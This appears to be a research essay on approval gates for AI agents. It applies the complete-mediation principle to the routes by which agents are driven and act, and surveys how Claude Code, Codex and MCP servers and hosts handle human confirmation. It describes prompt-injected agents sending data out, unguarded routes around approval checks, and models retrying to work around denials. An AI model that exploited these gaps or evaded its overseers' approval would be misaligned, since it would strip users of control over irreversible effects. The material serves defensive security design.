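# Complete mediation of human approval across every interface of an AI agent

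## What is complete mediation, and what does it ask of human approval?

Complete mediation is a computer security principle that requires a system to check every access to every protected object, with no way around the check. Engineers developed it in the 1970s for large computers that many people shared, and since 2025 several research groups have applied it to AI agents, which act on people's mail, files and accounts. Many agents ask a person for approval before taking a risky step, but this protects the person only to the extent that the agent cannot take the step without asking.

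In this literature, an agent is a language model that works towards a task by calling tools in a loop. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. The model itself produces only text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments, such as searching the mailbox for a certain phrase. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request.

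Suppose the user also wants the summary sent to a colleague. Sending it is an effect, meaning a change or disclosure outside the agent, and nobody can take the message back. A harness may therefore contain an approval gate, which is code that holds an action until an approver allows it. The harness displays the recipient and the text, and the mail tool runs only after the user clicks "allow".

A gate of this kind would matter even if models only made honest mistakes, but prompt injection makes it more important. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads, such as one of those emails, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, therefore treats the model as an untrusted component and places all enforcement outside it, much as an operating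 system has to handle any requests from a hostile program. The argument holds whatever the reason for the model's misbehavior, because manipulation, error and a misaligned goal can all lead to the same forbidden tool call.

### Anderson's three requirements

The idea of an enforcement point outside the untrusted program goes back to the US Air Force's wish to run secret and unclassified work on one machine for users with different clearances. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote up the findings of a panel on this problem. The panel worried most about the "malicious user", somebody with a legitimate account who writes programs to reach what the account does not cover. Commercial systems of the time had controls, but their designers had meant them to contain accidents. An agent under the influence of a prompt injection fits the description of the malicious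 user fairly well because it is already inside the system, holds real permissions, and can write programs.

Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, the idea that something validates each reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. He called the hardware and software that implement this idea the reference validation mechanism. The mechanism must be "tamper proof", must "always be invoked", and must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", with some assurance that the tests are complete. A program that can alter the mechanism can defeat its checks, and nobody has grounds for certifying a system if the whole mechanism can't be examined.

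Anderson wrote that the mechanism must always be invoked, and that if a system suspends it for some group of programs, those programs count as part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamperproof and small enough to test. By that rule, a plugin that a harness allows to act without asking for approval is part of the approval gate, whoever wrote it.

He tried the requirements on a real machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which is a reference monitor of a sort. For input and output, however, the program had to call GCOS III, most of which ran with the hardware's bounds check suspended, so the machine did not always invoke its check. One could count GCOS III itself as part of the mechanism, but with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too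 many to test exhaustively, and penetration teams had already got through it. Any designer of an approval gate faces the same tradeoff, because counting more software as part of the check covers more routes but makes the check harder to verify.

Anderson stated that the concept assumes positive identification of every user at all times, physical protection of the equipment, and secure lines between the users and the system.

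### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, offering them as warnings rather than absolute rules. One of them is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They called it the primary underpinning of a protection system and drew several consequences from it.

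The check must apply during initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. For an agent, this includes the seconds when the harness loads its plugins and settings, and the moment when it resumes a task after a crash, because the gate may not yet be running. The principle also requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. An approval gate must identify the source of the approval too, since a "yes" counts only if it came from the approver.

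Saltzer and Schroeder also asked designers to be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If someone's authority changes, the system has to update whatever it remembered. In their own example, looking up an access list at every reference to memory is slow, so they suggest copying the permission into a hidden register at first use and using that copy for later references. A change to the list then no longer affects programs that already hold a copy. To restore full control, the system must clear all the registers, so that the next use requires a new lookup. A standing rule in an agent harness, the "always allow" a user clicks once, is a remembered decision of the same kind.

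Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should deny access unless it has been permitted. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, the system refuses something legitimate and a user soon complains, whereas a failure to forbid something may never be noticed in normal use. A gate that requires approval only for commands on a list of dangerous ones has the unsafe default, because a command missing from the list runs without anyone reviewing it. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) describes a design for always-on agents that has the safe default. It refuses any kind of action that its specification does not list, and it treats data with no recorded origin as untrusted.

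Safe defaults don't protect against a wrong entry on the list of permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once required approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown places but mistakenly exempted one.

The 1975 paper also describes something close to the approval gate. Its glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access. The rule gives people a chance to judge whether the access is needed, which discourages abuse. The paper returns to prescripts when it discusses administrators who can rewrite the access lists of everyone below them. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that societies rarely leave such power unchecked. For example, a bank manager may pay out on a lost passbook only after advertising the loss, and a police officer needs a warrant to search a house. To model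 such checks in a computer, they describe adding a field to each object's access record. When an administrator tries to change the access list, the system first confirms the right to do so, then acts on the field's value. It may do nothing further, log the administrator's name, or delay the change by a day. It may also hold the change until a second person attempts the same one (the "buddy" system), or until a designated person sends a signal (the "court order").

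Those last two values effectively describe an approval gate. The human judgment comes after a permission already exists and does not replace it. In the paper's worked scheme, the prescript guards only changes to permissions, though the paper notes that a system could invoke one at every access to some piece of data. The paper describes the notion as essential and underdeveloped. In discussing the release of classified information, it calls a systematic way of interposing human judgment "a research topic".

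### What has to be trusted

Anderson requires the mechanism to be small, so we need to know which components count as part of it. The usual answer is those in the trusted computing base. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* (Lampson, 1990) calls a component trusted if its failure could stop the system from meeting its security specification, and defines the trusted computing base as the set of all such components. Everything that a component in the set depends on is also in the set. "Trusted" here means that the system's security depends on the component, whether or not the component is trustworthy.

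Lampson's first example is a lift. The controls that schedule several cars and answer calls from different floors may be very complicated, but a simple brake stops the car if it exceeds a fixed speed, whatever else goes wrong. The brake works independently of the other parts, so safety does not require trusting them. In his second example, clerks may prepare purchase orders with a large, complicated word processor, but the trusted part can be one simple program that displays the finished order and asks the user to confirm it. If a language model replaces the word processor, that program is an approval gate for an agent.

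That program is small, but under the dependence rule the code that draws the prompt must also be correct, as must the operating system that displays the prompt and delivers the click. For agents generally, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor as trusted, but not the model or most tools. The monitor may consist of several enforcement points, such as a gateway for tools and a proxy for network traffic, provided that together they catch every security-relevant action before it runs.

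The problem is worse when a model does the enforcing. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a probabilistic monitor might correctly refuse 99 per cent of forbidden requests, but an attacker can look for the 1 per cent it lets through. People are also part of the trusted computing base. Lampson counts a system's users and operators among its components and says that some of them have to be trusted. An approver is one of these trusted people, so the approval step stops nothing if the approver says yes to everything.

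### Complete mediation as a property of a graph

"Every access to every object" was fairly easy to picture when the objects were segments of memory and the hardware saw each reference. For an agent it helps to draw a map. Let the nodes be the pieces of software a request can pass through, with an arrow wherever one can call the next. Mark the inbound routes E, the ways to start, steer or answer the agent. Mark the protected effects D, and the places where the gate makes its check C. Complete mediation then holds under two conditions:

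1. Every path from a node in E to a node in D contains at least one node in C.
2. The check on that path decides on the effect at its end, with the arguments the effect will have.

The path condition requires the nodes in C to form what mathematicians call a cut, meaning that removing them would leave no inbound route to a protected effect. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) states the condition as V(π) ∩ C ≠ ∅ for every registered path π, where V(π) is the set of nodes on the path. Its motivating example is an agent with permission to grant read access to one code repository. The graphical dialog for granting access has a guard, but a command-line instruction that changes the same stored permissions goes through a different handler that has none.

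A small graph of the email-summary agent shows how such a gap arises. The protected effect is the summary leaving the machine. The two inbound routes are a terminal where the user types and a software development kit (SDK), a code library through which another program can run the agent. The two outbound routes are the mail tool and a shell command that uploads a file. The developers put one check inside the mail tool. They put another in the terminal's code for running shell commands, because they saw users working there. The SDK has its own code for running shell commands, which has no check.

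| Path | Where the gate checks |
|---|---|
| Terminal → mail tool → summary leaves | in the mail tool |
| SDK → mail tool → summary leaves | in the mail tool |
| Terminal → shell → summary leaves | in the terminal's shell code |
| SDK → shell → summary leaves | nowhere |

Complete mediation fails here, even though each check works perfectly and a tester at the terminal would see a prompt every time. How much the gap matters depends on the threat. Checking three of the four paths protects against random slips roughly in proportion to how often people use those paths. But if an injected instruction or the task itself leads the model to try other ways of sending the file, the checks give very little protection once the agent runs through the SDK, because it can use the shell. Saltzer and Schroeder drew a similar distinction about the unprotected systems of their day, many of which had features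 that prevented mistakes. They thought it wrong to claim that such features provided any security. The developers in the example could close the gap by adding the missing check, by moving the shell check to a point that both terminal and SDK runs must pass, or by removing the shell from SDK runs.

The condition on what the gate decides is needed because a gate can be on the path and still lack enough information about the action. The prompt "allow the agent to use the shell?" is on the path, for example, but doesn't describe the upload. Christodorescu and colleagues point to browser agents, which often act through clicks and keystrokes, where writing a policy makes no sense. They cite ceLLMate, a sandbox that enforces its rules on the web requests the clicks produce, where the meaning of the action is visible. They think checking only at the final layer of tool calls can leave gaps, and that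 finding the right layer is an open research problem.

The end points also need to be effects rather than tools. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, call two actions equivalent when they have the same effects, even if their syntax differs, and note that email, web requests, a browser, a shell and a remote agent may all send the same data out. Mediation therefore has to cover all equivalent actions. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) applies a similar test to a map that includes subprocesses and file stores as well as tools. Under that test, a class of action counts as mediated only if no reachable path with an equivalent effect bypasses authorisation.

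Complete mediation depends on an accurate list of the routes by which an agent can cause effects. The reference model of Zhu and Wang lists 12 families of effects, five interfaces and 60 routes. Their proofs assume that this list matches the deployed system exactly, so they don't cover any route it omits. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies in detail how a check on one proposed action should work, but leaves each deployment to establish that every path to the effect goes through the check. I would likewise separate the design of an approval prompt from the question of whether every route has one, because the quality of a prompt is no evidence about the routes that lack one. It has long been hard to show that no route is missed. Saltzer and Schroeder said that showing a system prevents all unauthorised use means proving a negative, and researchers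 met the same difficulty when they tried to verify that the Linux kernel's security hooks precede every controlled operation.

### Three questions in the word "approval"

A vendor who writes that an agent "requires approval" may mean that a check runs before each action, that a person is asked about it, or that a person has considered the action and found it acceptable. Any one of these can be true without the others.

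Complete mediation concerns whether a check runs. Zheng and Yang distinguish the proposal, where the model suggests an action, from the admission, where a control authorises it, and from the effect in the outside world. A gate operates at admission, and complete mediation requires that no protected effect occur without one. It does not require a human at every admission. A gate that compares each call with a written policy, allows most calls and refuses the rest can satisfy the principle without prompting anyone.

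The reverse can also happen, when a model chooses to ask "Shall I delete these files?" in the chat and waits for a reply, but no code blocks the deletion until the reply arrives. A person has been consulted, but there is no gate, because the model could have skipped the question or could go ahead after a "no".

The mechanism does not check whether the person judges well. In *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising agents' tool calls with a formally verified core, the monitor checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but the design assumes that the reviewer judged correctly. That assumption may be wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the "human weak link" among its security principles, since a user may misunderstand a permission prompt and let a malicious program through. Saltzer and Schroeder had raised the same concern under the principle of psychological acceptability,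 arguing that people who must translate what they want to protect into a very different language will make errors.

The questions are separate, but a design that serves one can harm another. Lampson gives the example of a traffic light that must never show green to two conflicting streams of traffic. A light that stays red in all directions meets this safety specification, but he adds that drivers will lose patience and start to ignore it. An approval gate that stops every action to ask a person can fail in the same way, and no check on the machine's side will reveal the failure.

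## By what routes can an agent be driven, and by what routes can it act?

A list of an agent's routes has to include the inbound routes, through which people and programs drive it, and the outbound routes, through which it acts. Most of the examples below are coding agents because their vendors document both kinds in some detail.

### Inbound routes

The simplest inbound route is an interactive terminal, where a person types a task and watches the agent work. A person can also use the same agent from an editor or desktop client. The client is a separate program that exchanges structured messages with the harness, so an approval request must cross that link before anyone can see it. The Agent Client Protocol is an open standard for such links between editors and agents. OpenAI has its own protocol for Codex, its coding agent, and OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes it as the interface behind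 the company's VS Code extension.

A messaging gateway forwards messages from a chat app to the agent and posts the replies, so the person who should approve an action may be on a phone, far from the work. When a program calls the agent through an SDK, the program's author decides whether anyone sees an approval request. A headless run, such as one inside an automated build or one that a scheduler starts every night, has no interactive user.

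One agent can also drive another. A parent agent may start a subagent and give it a task, and separate sessions may send each other messages. These messages look like a user's instructions, but a model wrote them, and that model may have been following injected text. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code by default holds a message from another of the user's sessions until the user approves it, even in the mode that skips almost every permission prompt, unless the sending session identifies itself as skipping prompts too.

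### Outbound routes

The outbound routes differ in how much information the tool call alone gives a gate. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to external tool servers.

| Outbound route | How it causes an effect | What the tool call reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in tool | The harness's own code edits a file or fetches a page | The operation and its arguments |
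| Shell | The operating system runs a command line that the model wrote | The text of the command, but not all that the programs in it do |
| Script | The agent saves a program and then runs it | The command that starts the script |
| MCP server | A separate program carries out a named tool | The tool's name, its arguments and the server's own description of it |
| Plugin | A package adds tools, hooks, skills or servers to the harness | Whatever the added part would reveal |
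| Skill | The harness loads stored instructions, sometimes with scripts, into the model's context | Only the calls the model makes afterwards |
| Hook | The harness runs a preset command at a fixed moment, such as before each tool call | Nothing, because no tool call starts the hook |
| Subagent | A second agent works on a task from the first | The task description, and later calls if the same gate covers the subagent |
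| Browser | The agent clicks and types on websites where the user may be signed in | A click or an address, often without its meaning |

A single tool call can do a great deal if it runs a script. If a Claude Code user forbids edits to a directory, the harness blocks writes there by its own file tools and by shell commands it recognises. A script that opens the files itself can still write to them, so Anthropic points users who want firmer enforcement to the operating system's sandbox. Standing approval rules widen this gap. OpenAI found in its internal traffic that a sizable minority of users allow every command beginning with "python", which in effect approves any Python script the agent might later write. Claude Code suspends rules this broad while a model is reviewing actions and restores them afterwards.

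With MCP, the approval gate depends partly on labels supplied by the server. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a call to a tool whose server labels it destructive. If the server omits the label, that requirement doesn't apply.

Hooks and plugins can also help decide whether a call is allowed. In Claude Code, a hook can refuse a call that every other rule would allow. In the mode intended for locked-down unattended runs, a plugin component that Anthropic calls a "mod" can still approve some calls that the harness would otherwise refuse. Under Anderson's rule, that makes the mod part of the approval gate.

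### How many checks does that take?

A harness with five inbound routes (terminal, headless run, editor, SDK and parent agent) and six outbound routes (built-in tools, shell, MCP servers, plugins, subagents and browser) needs 5 × 6 = 30 checks if its developers write a separate one for each pair. Adding a messaging gateway as a sixth inbound route requires six more checks, and then adding a seventh outbound route requires another six, for a total of 42. The 60 routes in Zhu and Wang's reference model come from the same kind of multiplication.

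Putting a check at each outbound route, regardless of who is driving the agent, reduces the number of checks from thirty to six. Sending every request through a single check reduces it to one, but the developers must still confirm eleven connections: each of the five inbound routes must lead to the check, and each of the six outbound routes must be reachable only through it.

Suppose each of the thirty checks has an independent 1 per cent chance of being missing or wrong. The chance that all of them work is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent, so roughly one such harness in four has at least one hole. With a single shared check that has the same chance of failing, the figure is one in a hundred. The expected number of unprotected pairs is 0.3 in both designs, because a fault in the shared check exposes all thirty pairs at once. I still think the shared check is better, because an attacker needs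 only one hole, and developers are much more likely to notice a fault that affects every route than one that affects, say, only browser actions started through the SDK.

Real faults are correlated. A developer who forgets the SDK for one tool will probably forget it for several, so the chance of a harness with no gaps is somewhat higher than 74 per cent, but the gaps are larger when they occur.

### Who answers the prompt in current products

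Claude Code and Codex both have approval gates, but who approves depends on the inbound route. Anthropic's documentation covers Claude Code up to version 2.1.302. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)*, a vendor's guide, dates the earlier version 2.1.280 to 22 September 2026. OpenAI's documentation describes Codex as of May and June 2026, but Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* lists a newer release, 0.169.1, on 18 November.

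| Inbound route | Approver in Claude Code | Approver in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | By default a model on Pro, Max and Team plans, and the user on Enterprise plans or with an API key | The user, unless the settings assign a model |
| VS Code editor | The same defaults as in the terminal | The same, with the request going to the editor |
| Web | The user, in the browser or mobile app, though cloud sessions allow file edits without asking | An isolated container limits the agent, with its network off by default |
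| Headless run | Nobody, so the harness refuses whatever needs an answer | Nobody, and the agent can only read by default |
| Call from another program | That program's callback function | Whatever program acts as the client |

Two developers who type the same command in a terminal may have different approvers because they pay for different plans. Before version 2.1.228, Claude Code started every session with the user as approver unless configured otherwise. Users can still choose that mode and change modes during a session. Since version 2.1.247, the prompt for a shell command has also included an option that approves the command and has the model do later reviews.

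Codex sends most approval requests when the agent needs to go beyond its sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the agent's commands. Actions inside the limits run without a prompt. The harness sends each request to the client and, as OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness* explains, pauses the turn until the client responds. The user can assign these requests to a second model, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as a change of reviewer that grants no new permissions. The second model can review shell commands, network requests, MCP tools and visits to new websites, but requests to operate a desktop application still go to the user.

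Programs that run Claude Code through its SDK can supply a callback function, which receives a tool call and returns a decision. It looks like the natural place for an approval gate, but it comes last in a sequence of six steps:

1. Hooks can refuse the call.
2. Deny rules can refuse it.
3. Ask rules send it to the callback.
4. The session's permission mode may approve it.
5. Allow rules may approve it.
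6. The callback decides any call that is still open.

If a developer lists a tool as allowed and also writes a check for it in the callback, the check seldom runs, because step 5 has already approved the call. Anthropic warns that such checks are "silently bypassed", and the TypeScript version of the SDK now prints a warning for two of the settings that cause this. Anthropic advises putting a check meant for every call in a hook, since hooks run first and a hook's refusal holds in every mode.

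Subagents mostly inherit the parent session's permission mode. If the parent is planning, allowing edits without asking, using a model as reviewer or skipping prompts, its subagents do the same, regardless of their own settings. If the parent asks the user about most actions, a subagent may run in its own mode, but since version 2.1.267 that mode can't be the one that skips prompts. When a model reviews the parent's actions, it also reviews the task before the subagent starts, each action the subagent takes, and the full history at the end.

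OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, has a simpler arrangement. According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), the program creates one approval manager at startup and passes it to every later component, including subagents. The terminal shows a dialog that blocks until the user answers, while the web interface checks periodically for a reply. Both implement the same contract, so the agent's code does not depend on which one is in use. The paper doesn't test whether every effect goes through the manager.

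### When nobody is there to answer

If a rule requires approval and no approver is available, a gate can refuse the action, let it proceed, queue the request or hand it to a model. A gate that cannot complete its check fails closed if it refuses the action and fails open if it lets the action proceed.

In an ordinary headless run, Claude Code refuses any action that would prompt for approval. If a host program is supposed to answer requests, it waits for the host instead. Version 2.1.259, which Morph dates to 2 September 2026, added a setting for runs where no person is available through the host to answer. Anthropic says that with this setting on, Claude Code denies anything that would have prompted, without consulting the host, unless a hook allows it. Codex gets a similar result by fixing the limits in advance. According to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* and a Chinese edition from September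 2026, *非交互模式*, headless runs have a read-only sandbox by default. emsi's *Approvals and sandbox* documents a Python library for driving Codex that declines each request if the programmer has registered no function to handle it.

A refusal stops one action but leaves the agent running, so the model may try another way to do the same thing. Claude Code's new setting instructs the model not to retry, and after a reviewer's denial, Codex instructs the model not to work around it to reach the same outcome. The model is an untrusted component and may not follow these instructions, so they protect the user only if the other routes have checks too.

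Both products also have settings that allow all or almost all actions to proceed. Their vendors recommend these settings only inside a container or similar controlled environment. Claude Code shows a warning the first time someone uses its version of the setting interactively, but shows none in a headless run.

Headless runs of Claude Code also fail open in ways that are easier to miss. In an interactive session, Claude Code prompts the user to decide whether to trust a folder and whether to connect the MCP servers that the project lists. A headless run shows neither prompt, and it runs the project's hooks and connects its servers even in a folder the user has never trusted. An automated job that checks out a stranger's code and starts Claude Code there can therefore run the stranger's hooks before the model makes any tool calls. The "bare" option skips the project's hooks and servers. Anthropic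 recommends it for scripts and plans to make it the default for headless runs. File reads have a smaller gap. When a model is the reviewer, an interactive user gets a prompt the first time the agent's file tools read outside the project, but a headless run allows the read without one.

A queue holds the action until somebody answers. It fails closed as long as no timeout counts as approval. The drawback is delay, since a nightly job that needs approval at two in the morning may still be waiting at nine. If an operator stops a waiting Claude Code run, the prompt stays unanswered, and the session continues the unfinished turn when someone resumes it. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* notes that a resumed headless run keeps its earlier approvals. Saltzer and Schroeder's worry about remembered checks applies here, because the grounds for those approvals may have changed.

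Handing the request to a model avoids the delay. Claude Code denies an action if its reviewer returns no verdict, and Codex blocks it if the review crashes, times out or produces an answer that the harness can't parse, so both fail closed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, an interactive Claude Code session goes back to asking the user, while a headless one without a host keeps working with the action still blocked. Codex instead aborts the turn after three consecutive denials, or after ten among the last fifty reviews.

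Failing closed does not protect against a reviewer that wrongly approves an action, because the check has run normally. OpenAI acknowledges that its reviewer can make mistakes, especially in adversarial situations. Anthropic removes tool results from its reviewer's input so that text planted in a file or web page cannot reach it directly. OpenAI includes relevant tool outputs, which gives its reviewer more context but also exposes it to such text.

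### What production systems ask people to approve

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that agent security depends mainly on how agents and people interact. They surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026, relying on public documentation and incident reports for the production systems. They found that 15 of the 21 systems had runtime approval, in which the agent pauses for a person to decide. Sixteen let people limit the agent's scope, for example to certain directories, and 14 let them write policies.

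Systems differ in what triggers an approval prompt. Claude Code's manual mode and the restricted mode of Google's Gemini CLI prompt the user by default. Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode do so when an action would cross the sandbox boundary. The code editor Cursor estimates risk and prompts above a threshold, and several security plugins look for dangerous patterns in the command. Other systems follow rules written by the user. Microsoft's agent framework lets the agent itself request approval when its confidence is low, which is not mediation on its own.

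The usual unit of approval is a single command, as in Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The LangChain framework and ChatGPT's Actions request approval for a call to a named tool. Devin, an autonomous coding agent, asks the user to approve a plan and later to review the finished code change. Some systems also accept one approval for a whole session. Larger units mean fewer interruptions, but each approval then covers actions the user has not seen. For example, after a user approves a plan, nothing checks the individual steps unless the harness compares each one with the plan.

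Wang and colleagues conclude that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. Later versions of Claude Code have weakened that claim. By early September 2026, a model reviewed most shell commands and network requests by default on three kinds of plan. Users' rules still apply first and a few actions still prompt a person, but the model decides whether a typical command outside those rules runs. The survey also found no production system that judges actions against the user's original request, but Anthropic now says its reviewer blocks actions that go beyond what the user asked for.

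The figure of 15 out of 21 systems with runtime approval includes any system that has at least one such mechanism anywhere. Claude Code qualifies because of its interactive prompts, although its ordinary headless runs never show one. The paper credits runtime approval with strong security on the ground that every sensitive action waits for explicit consent, but its survey did not test whether this holds for each route.

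## How often does deployed agent software put a person in the path by default?

An approval gate does little for people who never switch it on. The survey of 21 production systems counted products that have a gate somewhere, but not how many have it on by default. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the defaults for tools that agents reach through MCP, using the source code of tool servers and of the applications that call them. In most pairings of a destructive tool with an application, the tool can run without a person's approval.

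They call a tool "destructive" if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They assume that the server and the application are honest and that the risk comes from the model, so only a decision from outside the model counts as approval.

### How MCP splits the question between server and host

In MCP, the host is the application that runs the model and forwards its tool calls to servers. The host can prompt the user before it forwards a call, or the server can hold a call it has received and send back a question for the user.

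The Model Context Protocol recommends a human check on tool calls but does not require one. *Tools* (2026), part of the specification's July 2026 revision, says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. The same page advises applications to show confirmation prompts and to display a tool's inputs before calling the server, but it does not require any particular way of involving the user.

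Servers can help a host decide when to prompt by attaching tool annotations, which are labels for a tool's behaviour. Four of them are yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. If a server omits these hints, the specification defaults to the most cautious answer for each.

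Servers write their own annotations, so hosts must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, questioned the idea during review because he could not see how a client would use a flag it cannot trust, according to the maintainers' March 2026 post on the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. They write that annotations "aren't enforcement" and that anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox. The MCP interest group on annotations still lists their relation to human oversight as an open question.

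Elicitation is the protocol's way for a server to put a question to the user, whether to confirm an action or just to collect a missing username. In the current version it works as follows:

1. The host declares, with each request, that it can relay questions.
2. The server answers a tool call with a message that it needs input, and includes the question.
3. The host shows the question, and the user accepts, declines or dismisses it.
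4. The host sends the tool call again with the user's response, and the server decides whether to run the tool.

A server must not send an elicitation question to a host that has not declared support for elicitation. The Model Context Protocol page on elicitation requires servers to handle a host that fails to process a request, but Yao and colleagues point out that the specification leaves open whether the server should then run the tool or refuse.

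The server also can't detect whether the host has already prompted the user. A tool call carries the tool's name, its arguments and some details about the client software, but no record that a person clicked "allow", so server developers have to guess. A server that always asks for confirmation makes users answer twice if their host has its own prompts, while one that never asks leaves users of a host without prompts with no chance to refuse. The developers of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, skip their own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

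Many clients do not put a person in the path by default. One database server in the official registry has a tool that drops a whole database. The tool requests confirmation if the host can relay the question, and otherwise drops the database without it. By default, the coding agent Cline, the chat application LibreChat and two SDKs, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Semantic Kernel, neither relay such questions nor prompt before MCP calls. On any of them, a model can drop the database before a person sees anything.

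### What servers do before a destructive action

The official registry linked to 29,242 GitHub repositories, of which 17,554 were public, unarchived originals in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. Yao and colleagues took the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the rest. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in these 1,000 repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, using clues such as the word "delete" in a tool's name. The researchers sampled 366 of the flagged tools. Two language models from different companies labelled each one independently, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 269 destructive and sorted them into five tiers by what happens on a default call.

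| Tier | What the server does | Estimated share of destructive tools (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Runs the tool, with no label marking it destructive | 70% (43–88) |
| T1 | Runs the tool, but labels it destructive | 20% (6.1–44) |
| T2 | Runs the tool once the model supplies a confirmation argument or token | 8.9% (4.4–16) |
| T3 | Elicits confirmation if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs the tool | 0.2% |
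| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The study's main estimate for servers is that 90 per cent of destructive tools (95% interval 82 to 95) fall in T0 or T1, which have no server-side confirmation. Confirmation in T2 is typically an argument such as "confirm=true", which may prevent a hasty call but which the model can set without consulting anybody. T2 also includes servers that elicit confirmation from the user when they can and accept such an argument when they can't.

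To extend the results from 269 tools to the whole registry, the researchers weighted each tool by the number of tools it represents. Each repository in the random part of the sample represents (17,554 − 200)/800, or about 21.7 repositories. The program had provisionally placed 404 flagged tools from those repositories in T0, and the models labelled 71 of them, so each of the 71 counts as 21.7 × 404/71, or about 123 tools. A similar tool from the 200 most-starred repositories counts as only 7, so the estimate mostly describes little-known servers. Popular servers do not look safer, however. In the top 200, 43 per cent of the flagged destructive tools were in T0, against 34 per cent in the rest.

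The program missed most of the destructive tools, which weakens the estimate. When the researchers had every tool in 40 of the repositories listed, they found 319 destructive ones, of which the program had flagged 54. None of the 265 it missed required a person's answer. Adding these tools raises the share without server-side confirmation from roughly 70 per cent, on the flagged tools alone, to 90 per cent, so the estimate depends heavily on those 40 repositories. Dropping any one of the 17 that contained missed tools leaves the share between 87 and 91 per cent, but the split between T0 and T1 is much less certain, as the wide intervals show.

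The models' labels were mostly accurate. Two people labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers, and their tiers matched the models' for 58. They were sure whether a tool was destructive in 56 cases, and their labels matched the models' in 51 of those. In the other five, the models had labelled an action destructive that the people thought was reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The researchers also edited the confirmation code of 20 tools to put each in a known tier, left four others unchanged as controls, and wrote 30 artificial servers. Both models assigned all 54 to the correct tier.

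Elicitation is rare, and most servers that use it don't require an answer. Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention it. Of those, 19 contain a total of 168 tools that by default elicit confirmation before a destructive action. If the host cannot relay the question, 100 of these tools accept a flag from the model instead, 30 run without confirmation, and 38 refuse to run.

Two studies measured how often servers annotate their tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random and could start 195. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8 per cent had no annotations, and each server labelled either all its tools or none. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, queried remote servers and found at least one annotation on 74 per cent of 98,291 tools. That figure falls to 52.8 per cent without a single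 publisher that fills in every field and accounted for 45 per cent of the tools. Only 3.1 per cent of all the tools in this second study were labelled destructive, so a host that prompts only for tools with that label would seldom prompt. Treating unlabelled tools as destructive would lead the host to prompt for many harmless ones.

### What hosts do before forwarding a call

Yao and colleagues chose 41 open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 agent SDKs), favouring the most-starred projects in each category. An AI coding agent traced the path of an ordinary MCP tool call through each host's source code, assuming a fresh interactive installation or, for an SDK, the minimal use its documentation describes. A second agent from another vendor traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

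| Kind of host | Prompts the user | Decides from annotations | A model decides | No approval step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal coding agents (6) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Code editors and extensions (5) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Chat, workflow and other applications (14) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Agent SDKs (16) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| All hosts (41) | 7 | 1 | 1 | 32 |

The seven hosts that prompt are Gemini CLI, Crush, Kimi Code CLI, VS Code, Zed, Continue and Jan. Some make exceptions, such as VS Code, which skips the prompt for tools marked read-only and for servers in a sandbox. Codex CLI is the only host that decides from annotations. Its source code shows that it prompts unless the labels mark a tool as safe, so it also prompts for unlabelled tools. This goes further than the rule in OpenAI's documentation, which is about tools labelled destructive. Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI but has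 replaced the prompt with a model's judgment. On the other 39 hosts, a destructive label has no effect on whether the user is prompted.

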